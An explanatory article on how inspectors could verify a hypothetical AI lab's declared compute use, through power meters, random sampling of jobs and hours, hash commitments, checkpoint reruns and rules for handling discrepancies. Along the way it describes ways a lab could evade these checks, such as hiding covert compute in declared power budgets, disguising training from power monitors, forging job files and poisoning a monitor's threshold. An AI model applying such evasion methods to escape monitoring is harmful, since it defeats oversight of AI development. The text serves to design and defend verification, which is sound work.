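Suppose that an inspector does know how many chips a lab has. The lab's only site holds 10,000 accelerators, and the inspection covers 30 days:

10,000 accelerators × 24 hours × 30 days = 7.2 million accelerator-hours

According to the lab's job schedule, the accelerators were busy for 6.0 million of those hours and idle for the other 1.2 million. The inspector wants to know whether the lab used the reportedly idle hours for research that the agreement forbids. The lab is invented, and its figures are assumptions unless a source is given.

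### What the electricity meter can show

Assume that a busy accelerator, including its share of the server's power, draws 1 kW and an idle one 0.3 kW. Cooling and other overheads add 20%.

| | Busy hours | Idle hours | Computing total | With overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the lab declared | 6.0 GWh | 0.36 GWh | 6.36 GWh | 7.63 GWh |
| Every accelerator busy all month | 7.2 GWh | – | 7.2 GWh | 8.64 GWh |

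The second total is 13% higher than the first, so a meter can tell them apart if its error is less than about 6% in either direction. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an error of about 5% for the power readings from Nvidia's chips. Even those would just pass, although the inspector shouldn't rely on a sensor that the lab's own software reads. Smaller violations need a more accurate meter, because an error of 1% in the site's total is equivalent to about 126 accelerators working all month.

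The harder problem is knowing how much electricity the declared work should have used. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured a server with eight H100 accelerators:

| What the server was doing | Typical power | Per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.86 kW | 0.23 kW |
| Training an image classifier in small batches | 4.68 kW | 0.59 kW |
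| Training the same classifier in large batches | 6.26 kW | 0.78 kW |
| Training a language model to answer questions about images | 7.92 kW | 0.99 kW |

The assumptions of 1 kW for heavy training and 0.3 kW for idling were therefore reasonable, but power use while "busy" can also be little more than half a kilowatt. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) lists runs that used only about 0.27 kWh per H100-hour, though that figure may cover the chips alone.

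The overhead varies too. Vercellino and colleagues write that computing equipment can account for up to 90% of a site's electricity, which would make the overhead only 11% of the computing load. If the lab claimed an overhead of 20% but needed only 11%, it could run every accelerator all month on 8.0 GWh, only 5% more than its declaration implies.

With the measured values and an 11% overhead, the month could look like this:

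| What the accelerators did | Site total |
|---|---|
| Heavy training for 6.0 million hours, idle for the rest (as declared) | 6.91 GWh |
| Heavy training in every hour | 7.92 GWh |
| Heavy training for 6.0 million hours, the lightest training for the rest | 7.38 GWh |
| Large-batch classifier training in every hour | 6.26 GWh |

In the last row, the lab uses every accelerator all month and still consumes less electricity than it declared. Even a perfect meter at the site entrance would not reveal this, because the mistake would be in the inspector's estimate of how much electricity the declared work needed.

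Metering the power supply to each server, as Baker and colleagues suggest, helps more than installing a more accurate meter in the existing place. The lightest training that Latif and colleagues measured drew two and a half times as much power as an idle server, so even a crude meter on each of the lab's 1,250 servers should show which ones were idle and when. These readings would also exclude the power used for cooling, which would remove the argument about overhead.

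The lab could still hide extra calculations inside hours that it declares as busy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this on Nvidia's A100 accelerator. The energy needed for one calculation depends on the number format and on the numbers themselves. They ran the declared calculations on numbers that need little energy and used the energy saved for hidden work. The total energy use matched that of a run with no hidden work, and the hidden calculations used up to 41% of the chip's capacity.

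They also calculated the most work an operator could hide even if the meter were perfect. If the inspector knows only the declared number format, the limit is 116% of capacity, which can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. Rerunning the declared work to measure its energy use lowers the limit to about 34%, but only if the inspector also knows the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet verify. Further assumptions about the hidden work lower the limit to 6%. These are worst cases for a single type of chip, and a real operator might not achieve them.

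### When the lab declares every hour

More simply, the lab can declare all 7.2 million hours as busy and enter the 1.2 million hours of forbidden research as permitted safety testing. The inspector then expects 8.64 GWh, which matches the meter reading.

More detailed measurements can sometimes reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with each cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter at a site's entrance that took at least two readings a second. When the operator wasn't trying to hide training runs, the meter detected at least 96% of them within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An operator who made extreme changes to the amount of work in each step could hide up to 73% of five-minute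 periods, but the meter still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small-scale tests, this disguise also took roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a sensor on the supply cable of one real H200 accelerator. Kimpson recorded the current during permitted work and had a program flag any readings that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained undeclared training, including training disguised in five ways.

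Such sensors could reveal that a lab was training a model when it claimed to be answering customers' questions, but they could not distinguish permitted from forbidden research if both use the same model in the same way. To distinguish those, the inspector has to examine individual jobs.

### Drawing 50 jobs

The lab could also account for the 1.2 million hours by inventing permitted jobs that never ran. Suppose that its list has 2,000 jobs and that 100 of them, or 5%, are invented. If the inspector draws 50 at random, the chance of selecting at least one invented job is:

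1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92, or 92%

But the inspector also has to recognise the invented job as false.

| What happens when the inspector draws an invented job | Chance that the check exposes at least one |
|---|---|
| The inspector always recognises it | 92% |
| The inspector recognises it half the time | 72% |
| The inspector recognises it one time in five | 39% |
| The lab writes a convincing file for it after seeing the sample | 0% |

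The last row describes the situation at Equity Funding, where staff could forge a policy file after an auditor had asked for it. A sample of 50 will contain two or three invented jobs on average, so the lab can forge files for those and ignore the other 97 or so invented jobs. With a larger sample, it would only have to forge a few more files.

The inspector can improve the odds by drawing hours instead of jobs. To do this, the inspector picks an accelerator and a minute at random, such as accelerator 4,217 at 03:12 on the ninth day, and asks which job was running. The invented jobs are only 5% of the list but cover a sixth of the hours, so 14 of these draws give the same 92% chance as 50 draws from the list. Splitting the false hours among more jobs, or putting them into a few large ones, would not lower that chance.

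If the inspector checks 50 draws of hours and finds nothing false, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the hours are false. That could still leave around 420,000 false accelerator-hours, equivalent to more than 580 accelerators working all month.

### Fixing the records before the draw

To keep the lab from fabricating files on request, the inspector has to make it commit to them before anyone knows what will be sampled. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, lets the lab do this without revealing its secrets. It is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly create a second file with the same one.

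1. At the end of each day, the lab calculates a fingerprint for the complete file on each job, including its code, data, settings, saved results and running times.
2. It sends the inspector the fingerprints and a list of the jobs' hours, and keeps the files.
3. After receiving the list, the inspector draws the sample by a method that the lab can't predict.
4. The lab produces the chosen files, and the inspector recalculates their fingerprints.

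If a fingerprint doesn't match, the lab has changed the file or produced a different one. The list also prevents the lab from adding a job later to explain a suspicious hour of computing.

A fingerprint shows that a file existed by a certain time, but the file may be much older, so the lab could submit last year's genuine training run as this month's work. Baker and colleagues suggest making a job's results depend on a value the inspector supplies. For example, the inspector could issue a random number each morning, and the lab could use it to set the order of the training data. If a result depends on Tuesday's number and the inspector receives its fingerprint on Wednesday, the lab must have produced the result between those two times.

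The inspector should draw the sample only after the fingerprints for the whole period have arrived. Baker and colleagues warn that a lab could change what it does next if it learns during a job which results the inspector has sampled.

A lab can still fingerprint a false file. It would have to invent all 100 jobs in advance instead of two or three afterwards, but software can write logs in bulk. An inspector should trust a large volume of logs no more than Wirecard's 200 million payment records, and therefore needs to ask for something hard to fake.

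### Rerunning part of a job

A rerun, like Wirecard's test transfer, demands more than paperwork. A training job regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints from the fingerprinted file and loads the first. The declared code then runs on the declared data, and the inspector compares the result with the second checkpoint. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) measures the match roughly like this:

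relative error = distance from the rerun result to the second checkpoint ÷ distance between the two checkpoints

If training moved the weights by 100 units and the rerun ends 2 units from the saved result, the error is 2%. For a job that used a finished model, the inspector can rerun some of the job's instructions and compare the answers.

A match shows that the declared code and data lead from the first result to the second. It doesn't show that the lab ran the job only once. It also doesn't show why the lab ran the job, so a mislabelled job will pass.

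Even for an ordinary training job, a rerun can match the lab's records when those records are false. Baker and colleagues describe code that appears to train a model but copies finished weights from a file labelled as training data. When an inspector reruns the code, it copies the same weights again and matches the record exactly. A lab could also join parts of separate training runs and present them as one. If only one of a run's 1,000 segments contains a false join, an inspector who reruns ten segments at random has a 1% chance of including it.

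The defence is to test every segment with checks that need less computing. The weights shouldn't jump, and the model should fit the data it was just trained on better than older data. Researchers have tested these checks only in limited experiments, and a lab may find ways round them.

Available computing power limits how much the inspector can rerun. Rerunning 1% of the month's work would take 72,000 accelerator-hours, or 100 accelerators running for 30 days. Rerunning one hour of a 5,000-accelerator job would take those 100 accelerators more than two days, if they could run it at all.

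Honest results also vary between runs. Computers round the numbers they calculate, so the order of additions can change the answer. Suppose that a computer keeps only three significant digits:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, because each sum rounds back down to 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up

Such differences accumulate over a long training run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that two types of chip can produce different weights from the same data in the same order. If the inspector accepts approximate matches to allow for this, a forger can exploit the tolerance, and the paper notes that this made an earlier scheme called "proof of learning" open to forgery. It proposes that the lab record extra information during training so that the inspector can remove the effects of the hardware.

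Finished models are easier to rerun. Baker and colleagues think exact matches are feasible if the lab uses whole-number arithmetic and records both its random choices and which requests it processed together.

Protecting the lab's secrets is harder, because the inspector needs its code, data and weights. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that could run the check without revealing the model or data. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state. The cluster that both sides could trust also doesn't exist yet.

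For now, the inspector could choose a segment on the spot and watch the lab rerun it on its own machines. This is weaker evidence, since the machines could display a stored result. The inspector could make that harder by asking for a small change to the data or settings and checking that the result changes as expected.

### What to do with the findings

Most discrepancies at an honest lab will be mistakes. Suppose 2% of genuine job records contain an innocent error, such as a wrong finishing time, and the inspector draws 50 jobs. At a dishonest lab, another 5% of the jobs are invented, and the inspector notices something wrong with every invented job in the sample.

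| Discrepancies needed for an accusation | Chance of accusing the honest lab | Chance of accusing the dishonest lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 97% |
| 2 | 26% | 87% |
| 3 | 8% | 68% |
| 4 | 2% | 46% |

No row is satisfactory. An inspector who acts on a single discrepancy will usually accuse the honest lab, and one who waits for four will usually miss the dishonest one. Following up every discrepancy and counting only those that remain unexplained works better. If a real job has the wrong finishing time, the inspector can correct it from the server's meter, but the lab can't produce real results for a job it invented.

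Automatic alarms need the same treatment. Kimpson's sensor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, 10,000 accelerators would produce about 800,000 false alarms a month. He compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

A lack of alarms doesn't prove that the lab ran only permitted work, either. In Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to the recordings used to set the alarm's threshold made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, and it raised no alarms on permitted work. The inspector should therefore make sure that only permitted work runs during the recordings, and later test the monitor with known cases of forbidden work. These cases should resemble permitted work as closely as possible, because a monitor with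 a corrupted threshold may still catch the obvious ones.

The agreement should set out in advance what happens when a check fails:

| Finding | First step | If that doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| An outside record contradicts the lab's | Copy the relevant files, then ask the lab to explain | Investigate that site or project more closely |
| The lab refuses to provide a file or allow a rerun | Offer a way to do the check that protects its secrets | Treat the refusal as a breach and the hours as unexplained |
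| A file arrives late | Compare it with the fingerprint received earlier | Treat a file with no matching fingerprint as missing |
| An outside holder, such as a utility, doesn't answer | Try another contact, then another outside source | Record the item as unconfirmed, but don't count it against the lab |

An inspector who finds a contradiction should copy the files before asking about it, because the lab will learn from the question which records to change. The lab's explanation also needs support from someone outside the lab. If the lab says the meter was faulty, the utility can test it.

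A lab may have a good reason to refuse, such as protecting customers' data. But if refusing carried no penalty, a dishonest lab would refuse whenever the sample included an invented job. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make non-cooperation itself a violation, so the inspector wouldn't have to prove what the lab was hiding.

Lateness matters much less once the inspector has the fingerprints. If a file arrives a week late but matches its fingerprint, the lab didn't change it during that week. Without an earlier fingerprint, the inspector can't tell whether the lab spent the week writing it.

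An outside record holder's silence is different from a refusal by the lab, because the lab may have no influence over the holder. The lab's own copy still can't replace the holder's record. If the holder says it needs the lab's permission to answer and the lab won't give it, the inspector should treat that as a refusal by the lab.

If 2 of 50 randomly drawn hours remain unexplained, the inspector's best estimate for the whole month is 4%, or 288,000 accelerator-hours. The sample is so small that the true figure could be much higher or lower, so the next step is to draw more hours from the same servers or project. If doubts remain, Baker and colleagues describe stronger measures, such as letting people read code that only programs had checked before. In an emergency, the inspector could demand that the lab switch off some or all of its accelerators during the investigation, but this would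 be very expensive for an honest lab.

A backdated file should lead to a closer investigation even if it is the only problem in the sample. A clerk can easily enter the wrong finishing time, but ordinary mistakes rarely produce a complete file that someone wrote after the draw and dated before it.
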